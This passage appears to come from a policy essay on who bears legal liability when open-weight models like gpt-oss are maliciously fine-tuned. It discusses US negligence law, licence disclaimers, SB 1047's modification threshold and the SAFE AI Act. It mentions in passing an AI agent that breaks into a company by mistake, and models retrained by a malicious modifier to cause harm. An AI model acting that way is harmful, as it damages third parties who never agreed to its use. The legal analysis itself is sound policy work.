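In the United States, a victim would mostly rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. Courts would have to decide whether the developer could foresee the modification, whether it took reasonable care and whether the modifier's deliberate act broke the causal link between the release and the harm. Licence terms may not protect the developer much. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims liability to people who use the model, but a victim who never used it hasn't agreed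 to that disclaimer.

Adversarial fine-tuning could count both for and against a developer in court. It is evidence of care, but it also proves that the developer foresaw hostile modification and knew roughly what it could achieve. A developer that never ran the test could claim ignorance. If courts accepted that claim, developers would have a reason not to test, so legislators should require the test or treat its absence as evidence of carelessness.

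California nearly adopted a specific rule in 2024. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have kept the original developer responsible for reasonable care over modified versions unless someone else spent more than $10 million and a large amount of computation on fine-tuning. The new version would then have counted as that person's model. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, so it wouldn't have applied to gpt-oss-120b. The developer of a covered model would have remained responsible for modifications by an adversary with a seven-figure budget. California's current law is mainly about transparency, and its fines go to the state, not to victims.

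The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals before Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That fits an AI agent that breaks into a company by mistake, but it is much less clear that the act would cover a model that did what a malicious modifier had trained it to do.

A developer's written allowance for later modifications could help courts divide responsibility. A developer that had allowed for a $1 million modification could hardly call a $500,000 one unforeseeable. A company that spent $20 million retraining the model would have a much weaker case for blaming the developer. But developers might write down small allowances to limit their liability, so courts could safely use the figure only if someone else had set the assumptions behind it.
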